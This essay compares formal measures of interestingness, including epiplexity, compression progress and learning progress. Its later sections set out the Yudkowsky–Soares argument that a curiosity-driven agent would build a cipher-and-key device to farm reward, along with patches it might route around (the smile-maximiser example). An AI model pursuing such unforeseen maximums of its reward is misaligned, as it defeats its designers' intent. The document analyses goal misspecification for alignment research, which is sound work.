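Sophistication is measured in bits and logical depth in steps, but the two measures are nearly the same once we convert steps into bits with the Busy Beaver function. BB(*n*) is the longest time that any halting program of at most *n* bits can run, and it grows faster than any computable function. Its inverse converts a running time *t* into the length, in bits, of the shortest program that runs for at least *t* steps and then halts.

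*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* proves that depth, converted into bits in this way, equals sophistication, up to changes in both the score and the slack that grow only logarithmically with the string's length. In one direction, a model for *x* halts on every index, so a slightly longer program containing the model can compute the running time of the slowest index, which is at least the running time for *x*. In the other direction, suppose a nearly shortest program for *x* takes *t* steps. A program that runs for at least *t* steps can then serve as the clock in the model we used for pi, with the program for *x* as the index.

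The conversion reduces the hash chain's score to almost nothing. Four and a half days of computing is perhaps 10^16 elementary steps, and a program of a few dozen bits can count that high. The same applies to any number of steps a computer could carry out before the stars burn out, so the products of all feasible computations score near zero on the Busy Beaver scale.

Both measures can account for what an observer already has if we let every program read her data for free. Relative to a copy of itself, the book has almost no sophistication, and its depth is only the time needed to copy it, which fits the intuition that interest fades with familiarity. However, whether the two measures agree then depends on which Busy Beaver scale we use. Suppose the observer has the number of halting programs that the non-stochastic string's program stores. She needs only a few hundred more bits to print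 the string, so its sophistication relative to her data is tiny. But the computation still takes almost as long as before, which converts to nearly 498,000 bits on the ordinary scale. The two measures agree again only if the programs that set the scale can also read her data.

### Epiplexity

Aaronson and colleagues suggested that limits on computing time might rescue sophistication. Replacing K(x) in the definition with time-bounded complexity, the obvious way to impose such a limit, makes the clock model fit every string, because the shortest program within the time limit finishes in time by definition. Finzi and colleagues prove that, with enough slack to cover the clock, every string has a sophistication below a fixed constant.

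Their own measure, epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), puts a stricter condition on the model. It must be a program *P* that can calculate the probability of any given string, and also draw samples, within *T* steps. For a source *X* of strings, the best such program is

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\big\}$$

The length of *P*\*, |*P*\*|, is the epiplexity of the source, S_T, and the average surprise that remains, E[−log₂ *P*\*(*X*)], is the source's time-bounded entropy, H_T. The clock model no longer works, because it could calculate a string's probability only by finding the programs that print it, which would take too long.

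Suppose a source enciphers a million zeros with a new random key each time. Its ordinary entropy is only the 128 bits of the key. But if a generator turns random keys into *n* bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses, except with a small advantage ε, Finzi and colleagues prove that

$$H_T > n-2-n\varepsilon,\qquad S_T\le \text{constant}+n\varepsilon$$

for observers with polynomial time limits. The encrypted blank therefore counts as about a million bits of noise with hardly any structure, which is how it looks to everyone without the key. Hash chains with random starting values should also score low. They are noise to an observer who can't finish the computation, and a short program describes them for one who can.

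Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods takes the network's loss on each training example when it first appears, subtracts the loss it would have at the end of training, and adds up the differences. This sum is the area between the learning curve and its final level. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for simple patterns, because it falls at once. The second method is more rigorous and typically takes two to ten times as long. Its estimates are usually several times lower, but both methods give largely the same rankings.

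They tested the measure on rows of 64 black or white cells, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A network was given a row and had to predict what the row would look like 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces regular patterns, it soon predicted perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. It made no progress on rule 30, which therefore had maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, small structures travel and collide, and the network kept improving slowly, which gave a high epiplexity. All three programs are about equally short and fast, so neither K(x) nor logical depth would separate them much.

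More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. In a variant with 64 steps of rule 54, small networks learned more about the travelling structures as their budgets grew. Above a certain budget, a network that wrote out intermediate rows did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that knowledge can have a similar effect, since the structure in simulated price histories can collapse for a learner who already has the simulator's code.

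Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity in real data and found the most in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images, where more than 99% of the information was random. They also used published learning curves to derive a formula for the epiplexity of large datasets. With their constants, and in the limit of unlimited computing power, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, which is about 3% of the total information. It gives about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images.

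High epiplexity may also make data more useful for training. When Finzi and colleagues put the final board before the moves in records of chess games, the games became harder to predict and their epiplexity rose. After further training, a network that had learned from these records judged positions much more accurately than one that had seen the moves first, though it was no better at chess puzzles. This is only one comparison, and the researchers stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure whether or not it is relevant to a given task. It also does not measure whether people care about the structure. It is little help in choosing a book, because a single book contains too little text to justify an elaborate model of English.

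### What fools epiplexity

A quiz on the random table is a simple superstimulus for the learning-curve estimate. Each training example gives the number of a randomly chosen cell, then the bit in that cell. In five million examples, each cell comes up about five times. A network that memorises every answer has a loss of 1 bit the first time a cell comes up and zero after that. The area under its learning curve is therefore nearly a million bits, and the estimate counts all of them as structure, though the network has only memorised random bits.

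The formal definition avoids this problem. A short program can check whether a cell has come up earlier in the list and, if not, give both answers a probability of one half. Its total description is at most as long as the one for a program that contains the table, but nearly all of that description counts as randomness.

The definition itself fails when a source uses a secret key. Suppose the source picks random inputs and prints each one next to its scrambled version, always using the same long key, which was chosen by coin tosses. A program that contains the key predicts every scrambled version perfectly, but a program without it cannot work out the key in time and has to treat the scrambled versions as noise. Encoding that noise takes more bits than storing the key, so the best model contains the key, and the key's arbitrary bits count as structure.

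Finzi and colleagues use such a source to prove that high epiplexity is possible. Their proof guarantees only that epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the string's length, which is on the order of twenty bits for a million-bit string. If we assume that an attacker's chance of telling the scrambled versions from noise shrinks exponentially with the length of the key, the same argument gives an epiplexity proportional to that length.

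No efficient learner could find this structure. The definition limits the model's running time but not the time needed to find the model, whereas the estimates include training time. The learning curve of a network trained on the scrambled pairs would stay flat, so the estimate would correctly be close to zero. Both the quiz, which fools the estimate, and the secret key, which fools the definition, make random bits count as structure because a model gains by storing them.

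## Learning progress and compression progress

Epiplexity measures the total structure a learner extracts from a source during training. Jürgen Schmidhuber's older definition of interestingness uses the slope of the learning curve. An object interests an observer while she is getting better at predicting or compressing it, and bores her once she stops improving, whether she has understood it completely or not at all.

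### From error to improvement

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber recounts that the curious agents he designed in 1990 earned their reward from prediction error, on the assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. This assumption fails for noise and for patterns that are too hard for the predictor. In 1991 he proposed rewarding the improvement itself, and trained a second network to predict how much the first would change. Noise gives a predictor wildly varying targets, but they change its parameters little in the long run, so the second network could learn to expect little improvement from noise.

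In a version from 1997, two programs proposed small computational experiments to each other and bet on the results. When they disagreed, the system ran the experiment and the winner took the loser's stake. Each program could therefore gain only from regularities that the other had not yet found.

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the theory a general form. It combines a model of the world, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a reward for each improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner that learns which actions earn these rewards. The reinforcement learner should look for things that the model "does not yet know but can easily learn" (Schmidhuber, 2010, *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*).

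### Bits saved on the stored history

The exact definition uses compression. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, assumes that the agent stores everything it has observed. He defends this assumption with a rough estimate that a brain with 10^10 neurons, 10^4 synapses per neuron and 3 bits per synapse could hold about 100,000 bits for every second of a human life.

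Let *p* be a program that reprints the agent's whole stored history, and ℓ(*p*) its length in bits. When the agent replaces its program with a better one, its reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r = \ell(p_{\text{old}}) - \ell(p_{\text{new}})$$

The program has to contain the agent's model *M* of the world and also everything that the model fails to predict. Its length is therefore roughly

$$\ell(p) \approx |M| + \sum_i -\log_2 M(x_i)$$

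where the sum is the model's total surprise at the stored observations.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is the law of gravity, a short piece of code that compresses many observations of falling apples. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 falls at 20 bits each. The law takes 500 bits to write down and leaves 5 bits of measurement error per fall. The description shrinks from 20,000 bits to 5,500, so the reward for the discovery is 14,500 bits. With only 20 falls on record, the law would lengthen the description from 400 bits to 600. The law shortens the description only when there are more than 33 falls, which helps keep the agent from inventing a law for every coincidence.

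Compression progress must compare the old and new programs on the same history. If the reward were instead the rise in the agent's overall compression ratio, an agent with a million bits of noise in memory could stare at a white wall until it had nine million blank bits as well. Its ratio would rise from zero to almost 90% without any learning. When the two programs are compared on the same history, they compress the wall equally well, so the reward is zero.

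Schmidhuber also offers a version that adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, so halving the time counts the same as saving one bit. The penalty is mild, since the hash chain's four and a half days of computation, or about 10^16 steps, would add 53 bits.

### Interestingness as the growth of beauty

Schmidhuber connects this reward to a theory of beauty. Among comparable objects, the most beautiful one to a given observer is the one she can describe in the fewest bits. If she needs ℓ_t(*x*) bits for an object *x* at time *t*, we can write its beauty *B* and its interestingness *I* as

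$$B_t(x) = -\ell_t(x), \qquad I_t(x) = \frac{dB_t(x)}{dt}$$

(*Driven by Compression Progress* calls beauty proportional to the number of bits, but shorter descriptions count as more beautiful throughout, so the formula needs the minus sign.)

Faces illustrate the difference between beauty and interestingness. An observer who has seen many faces can store a prototype and encode each new face by its deviations from it, so a face close to the prototype takes few bits and looks beautiful to her. Schmidhuber drew a woman's face whose main features lie on a simple geometric grid. Most viewers notice that the features fit together, but few can tell how. On his account, the face is interesting while they are discovering this regularity, and afterward it becomes boring even to those who still think it beautiful.

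Birkhoff's ratio gives an object a fixed score. Schmidhuber argues that no balance between the expected and the unexpected is objectively ideal, because the ideal balance changes as the observer learns. A song with an unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds arbitrary at first, becomes absorbing once the listener starts to hear the pattern, and is boring after ten plays in a row. Listeners who know the principles of Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than those who don't. Schmidhuber remembers grinning in the mirror each time he managed to juggle three balls for a few seconds longer.

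People who replay songs they know by heart are a problem for this theory. Schmidhuber excludes such pleasure if it comes from something other than learning, as when a song recalls a first kiss. That is reasonable in that case, but the theory becomes hard to refute if every lasting pleasure is excluded this way. He did propose testing it directly by asking people whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

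### What the test objects earn

After a few dozen zeros from the blank tape, the observer expects only zeros. From then on, her old program and her new one both encode each further zero in almost no bits, so there is no difference to reward. Her total reward for the tape is at most 20 bits.

The noise source yields no reward for the opposite reason. A frame of static adds 32,768 bits to both the old program and the new one, because static can very rarely be compressed by more than a few bits.

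She also gets no reward for anything she already understands. When she rereads a book she has memorised, her old program already encodes the second reading as a reference to the first, and no new program can compress it much further.

The digits of pi pass through all of these stages. An observer who looks only for statistical patterns needs a million bits for a million digits, both before and after studying them, so her reward is zero and she cannot distinguish pi from noise. If she finds the rule, her description shrinks to about 2,000 bits and she earns 998,000 at once. She then earns almost nothing from a second million digits, because the rule already predicts them. She gets no smaller rewards on the way to the rule, so until she finds it, she has no reason under the theory to prefer pi to static. Schmidhuber accepts this, and his agents get bored by things that seem likely to remain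 incompressible, given their experience so far.

Learning progress and compression progress differ on the random table. An observer who memorises it reduces her prediction error from a million bits to zero, so her learning progress is as large as possible. But her model has grown by a million bits to store the table, so the total description is no shorter. The table is therefore a superstimulus for learning progress, as it is for information gain, but not for compression progress, which includes the length of the model.

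On the second look, an observer who has never noticed that printed tables stay the same would store two copies, then discover that they match and save a million bits. But she can make that discovery only once. Afterward, the program she already has will encode every second copy in few bits.

| Object | Learning progress from memorising (bits) | Compression progress for an observer who finds every short rule (bits) |
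|---|---|---|
| Blank tape | about 20 | 20 at most |
| Noise source | about 9 | about 0 |
| Random table | 1,000,000 | about 0 |
| Pi, encrypted blank, hash chain | 1,000,000 | 998,000 |
| Book | 250,000 to 400,000 | unknown, under 400,000 |

Three dull objects still outrank the book in the last column. This is easier to defend than the earlier rankings because the score applies to the moment of discovery. People would be excited to learn that a million random-looking bits come from a short rule, even if they never wanted to read the bits. The book can also score higher than the table shows, since the reward covers the whole stored history. For example, a book about malaria might let a doctor describe a hundred fevers she remembers more briefly.

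Compression progress fits four of the five intuitions given at the beginning. It does not capture the intuition that some subjects matter more than others, because a rule that saves a thousand bits gets the same score whether the records describe card games or fevers.

### Measuring progress while it happens

A faithful implementation would test the old and new models on everything the agent has seen, after every update. Over 35,000 steps, that is more than 600 million tests of each model. Schmidhuber suggests doing this work in the background, perhaps while the agent sleeps. The reward may then arrive long after the action that earned it, so the agent has to work out which action that was.

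Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe further difficulties for an agent that tries to learn where it can make progress. The sources of progress change over time, because the agent may have little left to learn from an object that was informative earlier. Measuring progress once can require a whole training run. And when a model trains on many batches of mixed data, it is very hard to tell which examples caused the improvement.

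The usual short cut measures progress on the latest observation alone. If *e*(*x* | θ) is the error of a model with parameters θ, the reward is

$$r_t = e(x_t \mid \theta_t) - e(x_t \mid \theta_{t+1})$$

where θ_{t+1} are the parameters after one training step on *x*_t. This is cheap, but a single observation is a noisy guide to how much the model has really improved. Bhaskara and Wang also point out that the reward takes no account of what the model forgets. A training step that improves the prediction for one place can spoil the predictions for ten others, and the agent still gets its reward.

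One-step progress also seems to be systematically biased. Suppose a learner predicts coin tosses by giving heads a probability, and after each toss it moves that probability a fifth of the way toward the result. It starts at 0.5 and sees heads, so it moves to 0.6, and its error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Then it sees tails and moves to 0.48, and its error falls from 0.6 to 0.48. Every toss yields "progress" of a fifth of the error, or 0.1 on average, forever. In this simple case, one-step progress is proportional to prediction error, so it has the same noisy TV problem.

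Testing the learner on its stored history removes the bias. If half the past tosses were heads, the average error over all of them is 0.5 whatever the learner's current number is, so changing the number produces no reward. Shrinking the steps over time would also help, but networks that train continually often keep the step size fixed.

A designer who sets negative rewards to zero, perhaps to suppress noise, creates another loophole. An agent that forgets something and relearns it should lose bits and then regain them, for a total of zero. If the losses don't count, the agent can earn the same reward each time it repeats the cycle.

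### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang found a way to reward improvement over the whole history without testing on the whole history. Consider one observation, made at time *t*. After every later training step, the model's error on it changes a little, and the ideal reward counts each change. When we add them up, the intermediate errors cancel, which leaves only the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards, the total over its life is therefore the sum of

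$$r_t = e(x_t \mid \theta_t) - e(x_t \mid \theta_{\text{end}})$$

over all its visits.

The final error isn't available in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each training step, the critic learns to predict the main model's remaining error at that location. The critic has to learn only one number per location, while the main model has to learn 200 pixels, so the critic can become accurate long before the model does.

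The test took place on the same half-noisy grid where prediction error and visit counts did worse than a random walk, which ended with an error of 2.35. The new results are averages over five runs:

| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
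| True noise level given to the agent | 1.74 | 95% |

The neural critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level of the random cells by step 400. The agent using this critic reduced the error below 3.0 by step 13,400, while the agent with one-step progress needed 34,400 steps and ended up worse than the random walk. Bhaskara and Wang blame the variability of the one-step signal, but the bias in the coin example may have contributed. They also set negative rewards to zero for every method that subtracts a baseline.

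Time spent in the learnable half explains only part of these results. The agent with separate estimates for each cell learned far more than the one-step agent, although it spent no greater share of its late steps in that half.

The method clearly succeeds on a small problem, but Bhaskara and Wang say they have not tested it in richer environments. Using it as a definition of interest calls for caution because the learnable half of the grid consists of shifted copies of one random 200-pixel pattern, so the agent succeeds by memorising arbitrary detail efficiently. The reward does not penalise model size, and a random table would yield the full reward until the model had memorised every cell.

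The critic can also misjudge subjects that take a long time to understand. It learns from the error that remains after a single training step, and for a hard subject this error stays high at first, as it does for noise. The agent may therefore leave before it makes any progress, and then it collects no evidence that would correct the critic. In the experiment, the agent moved at random 30% of the time, which kept it returning to places it had given up on. In a large world, random moves would rarely lead back to a neglected subject.

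### Novel and learnable

In their 2024 paper *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes and colleagues apply a related idea to systems that produce an endless series of artifacts, such as a culture or a research programme. They require the artifacts to be both novel and learnable to an observer. Let the loss *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error when she has seen everything up to time *t* and predicts the artifact produced at a later time *T*. The series is novel if *L* tends to rise with *T*, so that later artifacts surprise today's observer more. It is learnable if *L* falls as *t* rises, so that seeing more of the series helps her predict the same artifact.

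A series of blank tapes fails the first condition, because the thousandth tape is no harder to predict than the second. Static fails the second condition, because no amount of watching helps the observer predict it. Both conditions depend on the observer, so the same series may be open-ended for a mathematician but noise to other people.

A growing telephone directory satisfies both conditions. Suppose the directory gains a hundred subscribers with random numbers every day, and each day's artifact is a quiz on the entries so far. Someone who stops studying today will do worse on each later quiz, since more of the questions will be about subscribers added after she stopped. Someone who studies for another month will do better on any given quiz. The quizzes are therefore novel and learnable, but they would bore almost anyone. Neither condition accounts for the memory used to store the entries,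 and plain learning progress has the same weakness.

### Forecasting progress

All these rewards depend on past learning or on a guess about where it will lead. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask when it is possible to predict further progress on an object from the progress so far, without knowing what the object is about.

They join the observer's compressed store of experience and the new object into one string *x*. For each *r*, they plot the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *r* steps. With few steps, the program can do little more than quote the string, so the curve starts near the string's length. It never rises as *r* grows, and it ends at K(x). A sudden drop represents a discovery that requires a certain amount of computation. For the digits of pi on their own, the curve stays at a million bits until *r* allows enough steps to compute them, then drops to about 2,000,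 while the curve for the random table never drops.

Like logical depth, the curve leaves out the time needed to find a program, so the encrypted blank's curve drops within a second of computing time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat the curve as an optimal limit and think it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to it, but no learner without the key can do so for the encrypted blank.

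Their main theorem concerns the time since the last drop. They measure this time in bits, using the same Busy Beaver conversion that connects logical depth with sophistication. Suppose the last drop came at *m* bits and the search has now reached *t* bits without another. For a string of *n* bits, the probability of any further drop is

$$P(\text{further drop}) = 2^{-(t-m)+O(\log n)}$$

The proof works by counting strings. If the best description has *k* bits and the last drop came at *m*, then *m* of those bits describe structure and the other *k* − *m* are random filler. The filler can be anything, so about 2^(*k*−*m*) strings have this curve. Strings that drop again at *t* or later have more structure and less filler, and there are only about 2^(*k*−*t*+1) of them. Each extra bit without a drop therefore halves the chance of another drop, so if there is one, it will probably come soon.

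The practical advice is to work on whatever has produced a breakthrough most recently. In the theorem, the size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter, whereas many existing methods rely mainly on the size of recent progress.

The word "exponentially" can mislead here, because the bits measure running time on the Busy Beaver scale, not clock time. As with logical depth, a few dozen of these bits cover any feasible computation. For a million-bit string, the O(log *n*) correction is also an unspecified multiple of 20 bits. The theorem therefore gives no usable number for a search of realistic length. Herrmann and Schmidhuber concede that most of the running times involved are physically impossible, but defend the scale because it makes the result independent of any particular computer.

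### Three priors

The forecast also depends on which strings the observer expects to see. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors, which we can picture as three ways a monkey at a keyboard could produce a string.

- **Length prior.** The monkey types the string itself, so all strings of the same length are equally probable.
- **Algorithmic prior.** The monkey types a program and the computer runs it, so strings with short programs are more probable.
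- **Speed prior.** The monkey first types a time limit and then a program, so strings that take long to compute are less probable.

For example, an object's best description so far might have 300,000 bits, with the last drop at 500 bits and the search now at 1,000. Under the length prior, a further drop would save only 2 bits on average. Under the algorithmic prior, it would save 149,500 bits, because the expected final length is halfway between 300,000 and 1,000. A further drop is also about 300,000 times as probable under the algorithmic prior, so the expected progress is about 22 billion times as large.

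This optimism is only relative, because a further drop is extremely unlikely under either prior. After 500 bits of stagnation, its probability is on the order of 2^−500, and the ratio of twenty-two billion is only about 2^34. That ratio is also no larger than the kind of factor that O(log *n*) leaves unspecified. The derivation treats the unspecified factor as the same under both priors, so it cancels.

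Under the speed prior, the chance of a further drop is practically zero, because the next drop would require a program that runs enormously longer than the last one, and the prior makes such programs very improbable. An observer with this prior assumes that if a shorter description existed, she would have found it by now. Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard this extreme pessimism as partly an artifact of the Busy Beaver scale.

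### Running every small program

To test whether the trend holds at realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain size for up to 100,000 steps on three very different kinds of computer.

| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag | Reads the first letter of a word, adds the letters that a rule prescribes for it to the end, and deletes the first two | about 120 million |
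| Rule 110 | Updates a ring of 512 black or white cells by a fixed rule | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with eight one-character instructions, of which they used seven | about 2.3 billion |

They could plot the real curve for any output produced by several programs with different running times. They then averaged over all such outputs, weighting them by each of the three priors.

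As predicted, in all three systems remaining progress was largest just after a drop and vanished as the steps since the last drop increased, and the algorithmic prior gave higher estimates of it than the length prior. The speed prior's estimates were higher than the theory predicted. For Rule 110 they were close to the algorithmic prior's, because that system has no programs with very short running times.

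The agreement between such different machines is encouraging, but part of the decline was unavoidable. No output can improve after the last permitted step, so remaining progress must reach zero by then. The programs also had little room for a long series of discoveries, since eleven Brainfuck instructions contain at most 31 bits. And the experiment tried every program, while a learner has far too many to try and must search for good ones.

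### Content and long records of success

One objection is that people judge what is promising mostly by its content. A physicist expects an unfamiliar data set to yield a law because it resembles others that did. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that the physicist just has a more specific prior, and that the curve is the only general clue for an agent with no knowledge of the field. This seems right, but then the theory covers a complete beginner, and much of an expert's sense of what is interesting would be in the prior.

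Language models are one source of such a prior. OMNI, for example, uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find new and worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt it will generalise. A machine may not learn from the same things as a person, and a language model has no special ability to predict what it could itself learn next. It may also be a poor guide in areas that no human has explored.

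They also suspect that the theorem does not fit some of the most interesting objects. Living things, the weather and the Mandelbrot set seem to provide one discovery after another, each raising new questions. For these, a long record of progress should count for more than when the last drop occurred. No one has yet defined a prior that favours such objects. Trusting a long record is also risky, because an agent would then keep watching an encrypted stream whose keys appeared at regular intervals.

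## Objects built to yield endless compression progress

An agent can build an encrypted stream whose keys appear at regular intervals instead of waiting for one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he raised this objection with Schmidhuber in person.

### A question at the Singularity Summit

Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A live report by The New Atlantis (2009) recounts his example of a robot that gets bored in a dark room, because darkness is already fully compressible, while music gives the robot something to discover. He also treated caricature as compression, since a good artist can draw a famous face in only a few lines. The reporter was unconvinced, noting that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting and not the simple equations that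 may lie behind it.

The only account of the exchange that followed is Yudkowsky's own, from a talk at Stanford in May 2016. MIRI's *AI Alignment* contains an abridged transcript of the talk. In his telling, Schmidhuber presented "increasing the compression of environmental data" as the one goal that anybody needs to program into an AI, because both science and art increase it. During the questions, Yudkowsky agreed that science compresses data, but said the maximum increase would come from a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

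Yudkowsky gave this account of his exchange with Schmidhuber more than six years later, and he doesn't say how Schmidhuber answered. The New Atlantis covers only the talk, which it describes as a theory of intelligence, art and humour. It mentions neither the question nor a proposal to give an AI this single goal. Schmidhuber later answered written questions about dangerous AI in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He argued there that nobody can ensure that all AIs will be friendly, because users will give them many different goals, but he did not address the encryption objection.

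Schmidhuber had already published the goal, so the objection does not depend on what anyone said at the conference. In 2007, he wrote that an agent should act to find "previously unknown / unpredictable but quickly learnable algorithmic regularity". *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes this and gives the same counterexample. *The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the notes to Yudkowsky's Stanford talk, refers readers to Soares's paper for a fuller discussion.

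### The argument step by step

We can write the argument as follows.

1. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves on its stored history.
2. A cipher can make a perfectly regular block of data look random to the agent until it gets the key.
3. With the key, which is short, the agent can describe the whole block in very few bits.
4. The agent can build a device that repeats this with a new key each time.
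5. Nothing else the agent could do would save more bits.
6. So an agent that is good enough at maximising its reward will build the device and watch it.

The first premise is the definition of compression progress, and the next three describe ordinary engineering. Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 128-bit key and shows the result to the agent. The agent designed the device, so it knows the cipher and knows that the message is all zeros. Without the key, it still has to store all million bits.

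Then the device reveals the key. The block and the key together take 1,000,128 bits under the agent's old program. Its new program stores the key and an instruction to encipher a million zeros with it, which takes 128 bits if we ignore the instruction. The reward is about a million bits. In the earlier example, discovering the law of gravity from a thousand falling apples earned 14,500 bits, so one block earns about as much as 69 such discoveries. The device then starts again with another key. The old key doesn't help compress the new block, so the agent earns another million bits.

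The fifth premise, the least obvious, is that building such devices is the highest-scoring solution to Schmidhuber's goal. Soares states this without proof, but it nearly follows from the definition. Each bit the agent observes makes its description at most one bit longer, and its reward is the amount by which later discoveries shorten that description. It therefore can't save more bits than it has observed, apart from savings on anything it had stored at the start. The device lets it save 1,000,000 out of every 1,000,128. If the agent's senses take in a fixed number of bits per second, no laboratory or library could beat the device by more than about one part in 7,800.

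A source can come this close to the limit only if almost every bit looks random when it arrives and turns out to be redundant later. Few natural sources produce such bits. Static looks random forever, and an astronomer who knows the laws of motion can already predict most of tomorrow's planetary positions, so she saves no bits when they arrive.

### What the device needs

The device works only if the agent stores the block before it gets the key. If the key comes first, the agent can predict each bit as it arrives, so there are no bits to save later. The key must also be new for each block, because an agent that already has it can predict the next block. Finally, the agent's computing power must be limited.

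| Arrangement | Old program, block and key (bits) | New program, block and key (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key, revealed after the block | 1,000,128 | 128 | 1,000,000 |
| New key, revealed before the block | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| Same key as last time | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| New key, revealed after the block to an ideal compressor | 128 | 128 | 0 |

An ideal compressor would gain nothing from being told the key, because it could find the key itself. *Compression and Security* (Tychonievich, 2013) explains that most encryption schemes assume everyone knows the method and lacks only one small fact, such as a password, so an attacker can always try every possibility. The ideal compressor would try all 2^128 keys as soon as the block arrived, find the one that turns it into zeros, and store 128 bits from the start.

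An ideal compressor never makes progress, because it always describes its history *x* in K(x) bits, and K(x) doesn't change while the history stays the same. Compression progress can only reward an observer who has missed something, so we can't repair the theory by assuming an ideal observer. A faster computer doesn't help much either, because each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys to try but adds only one bit to what the agent has to store.

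With this device, the agent has found a real regularity in its data, and its description of the data is shorter. It has not corrupted its reward signal or deceived itself, so the device is not a form of cheating like the delusion box, in which an agent controls its own inputs.

People would probably enjoy the first reveal, when a million random-looking bits turn out to be a blank page. By the thousandth, they would expect another useless key and another blank page. The agent knew this before it built the device, so it learns nothing new except the random keys, which are arbitrary detail.

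### Unforeseen maximums

Soares calls this the problem of unforeseen maximums. A designer checks that the best outcomes she can think of for a goal are good, but a more thorough search finds one that scores higher and that she would not want. Yudkowsky attributes this to people mostly thinking of things they already like when they try to imagine the maximum. Someone who likes science and music will notice that both involve compression, and may stop looking for outcomes that score higher.

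An unforeseen maximum can also be a superstimulus, if it is dull as well as something the designer failed to think of. If Yudkowsky's account is right, the encrypted stream was both in 2009.

Machines have already found solutions of this type. Soares describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm used the tracks on its physical circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines, a possibility that the designers' simplified model of the board did not include.

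Tests on a weak agent may not reveal the problem. An agent that can't build a cipher can increase its reward only by studying what is around it, so it will behave like a scientist. Yudkowsky compares relying on such tests to drawing many balls from one barrel and assuming a second barrel has the same mixture.

Much of Schmidhuber's theory is consistent with the counterexample. Science, music and jokes may still interest people because they yield compression progress. But the counterexample refutes the converse, that people would be most interested in whatever yields the most compression progress.

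### Changing the reward

A defender of compression progress could patch the reward so that the device no longer earns any. Soares and Yudkowsky both expect such patches to fail, because an agent still maximising the same quantity will turn to the nearest plan the patch does not forbid. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI maximises smiles by giving people heroin. When the programmers forbid drugs, it alters people's brains so that they produce their own opiates. This prediction is about very capable agents in general, and a particular patch might still work. The following tests of four patches are inferences from the definitions, not published results.

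**Penalizing computation.** Schmidhuber's logarithmic penalty for running time is too small to matter here. Deciphering a million bits takes perhaps ten million steps, so the penalty would be about 23 bits out of a million. A penalty of one bit for every ten steps would cancel the whole reward, but it would also cancel the reward for compressing the digits of pi, because computing a million of them takes more steps than deciphering a million zeros. The same would happen with orbits and weather forecasts if computing them took more than ten steps for each bit saved.

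Penalizing the effort of discovery would make matters worse, because the device reveals its keys without any effort from the agent, while a scientist may work for years to find a law. Rewarding only what the agent works out for itself would block revealed keys, but a student would then get no reward for understanding Newton's laws when a teacher explains them. A device could also get around this rule by using weak keys, with only 40 unknown bits. At a billion keys per second, the agent would find one in about nine minutes on average, and it could watch the next block during the search.

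**The best-motivated repair is to count only discoveries that help with other data.** *Driven by Compression Progress* argues that any agent with goals should compress its history, because short explanations of the past usually help to predict the future. One of its examples is general relativity, which explained many deviations from Newton's predictions. Herrmann and Schmidhuber similarly consider an object most interesting when it makes the agent's earlier experience easier to describe. A key used for one block explains only that block, so the basic device yields no reward under this rule.

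However, the device could print a thousand labels of a thousand bits each, all enciphered with the same key, and attach them to a thousand unrelated things, like pebbles, library books and teacups. Revealing the key with the last label would help compress the other 999. To exclude this, the designer has to explain why the labels all count as one subject, while falling apples, tides and the moon are different subjects that gravity connects. Requiring the discovery to help with future data also fails, because the device can reveal each key halfway through a block.

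The repair would also exclude most puzzles. The identity of the murderer in a detective novel explains the clues in that novel and usually nothing else. Much like the device, a detective novel presents data that the reader can't explain and reveals a short key at the end, and the next volume has a new key. Many people read dozens of them, so the pattern of concealment and disclosure is not dull in itself. Readers also care about the characters and the clues.

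**Discounting progress the agent arranged itself.** An agent that builds the device knows almost exactly how much progress it will gain from each block. A designer could therefore subtract the progress the agent expected and reward only the rest. But if the agent's expectations are accurate on average, the remaining reward is zero on average for every plan, so the agent loses its incentive to do anything else as well as its incentive to build the device. The rule also penalises the ability to predict where progress will come, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider essential for a curious machine.

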